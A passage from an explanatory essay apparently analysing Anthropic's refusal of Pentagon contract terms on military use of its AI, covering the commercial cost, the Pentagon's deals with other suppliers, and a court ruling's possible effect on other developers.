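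The commercial damage is hard to estimate. Anthropic told the court that the designation would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, but it had a legal reason to emphasise the harm. The $200 million contract was small for a company that investors valued at $965 billion three months after the dispute became public, though losing defence contractors as customers might cost far more than losing the contract. The company could evidently still attract investors during its conflict with its own government.

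Leakage may have been very high. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on classified networks for lawful operations. Those agreements may contain their own limits, but if the military wants to use AI for something Anthropic forbids, it now has several other suppliers to ask. Anthropic has kept its own model out of such work, which may have been its main aim, but it has not necessarily prevented the work.

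The case is evidence that a company may keep a safety measure even when doing so hurts its business. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in the same week that it withdrew its promise to pause, so a general loss of resolve can't explain both decisions. The likely loss from refusing was large but limited. The losses from a pause would have grown every month, and the company might have lost its place among the leading developers. Giving in to the Pentagon would also have been very public, while refusing won the company praise that could offset part of the loss, as with the delay of the first Claude.

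The Pentagon was also a user limited by a safeguard, and it did turn against the company responsible. Unlike a biologist whose question was blocked, it could punish the developer. It objected to a supplier having the power to decide which lawful operations the military could carry out, which is a narrower position than rejecting AI safety.

The Washington ruling could still discourage other developers from limiting military use of their models. National Law Review suggests that it could let the government act against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. On that reading, a company that sets such limits risks losing defence work, even if a court accepts that it acted in good faith.
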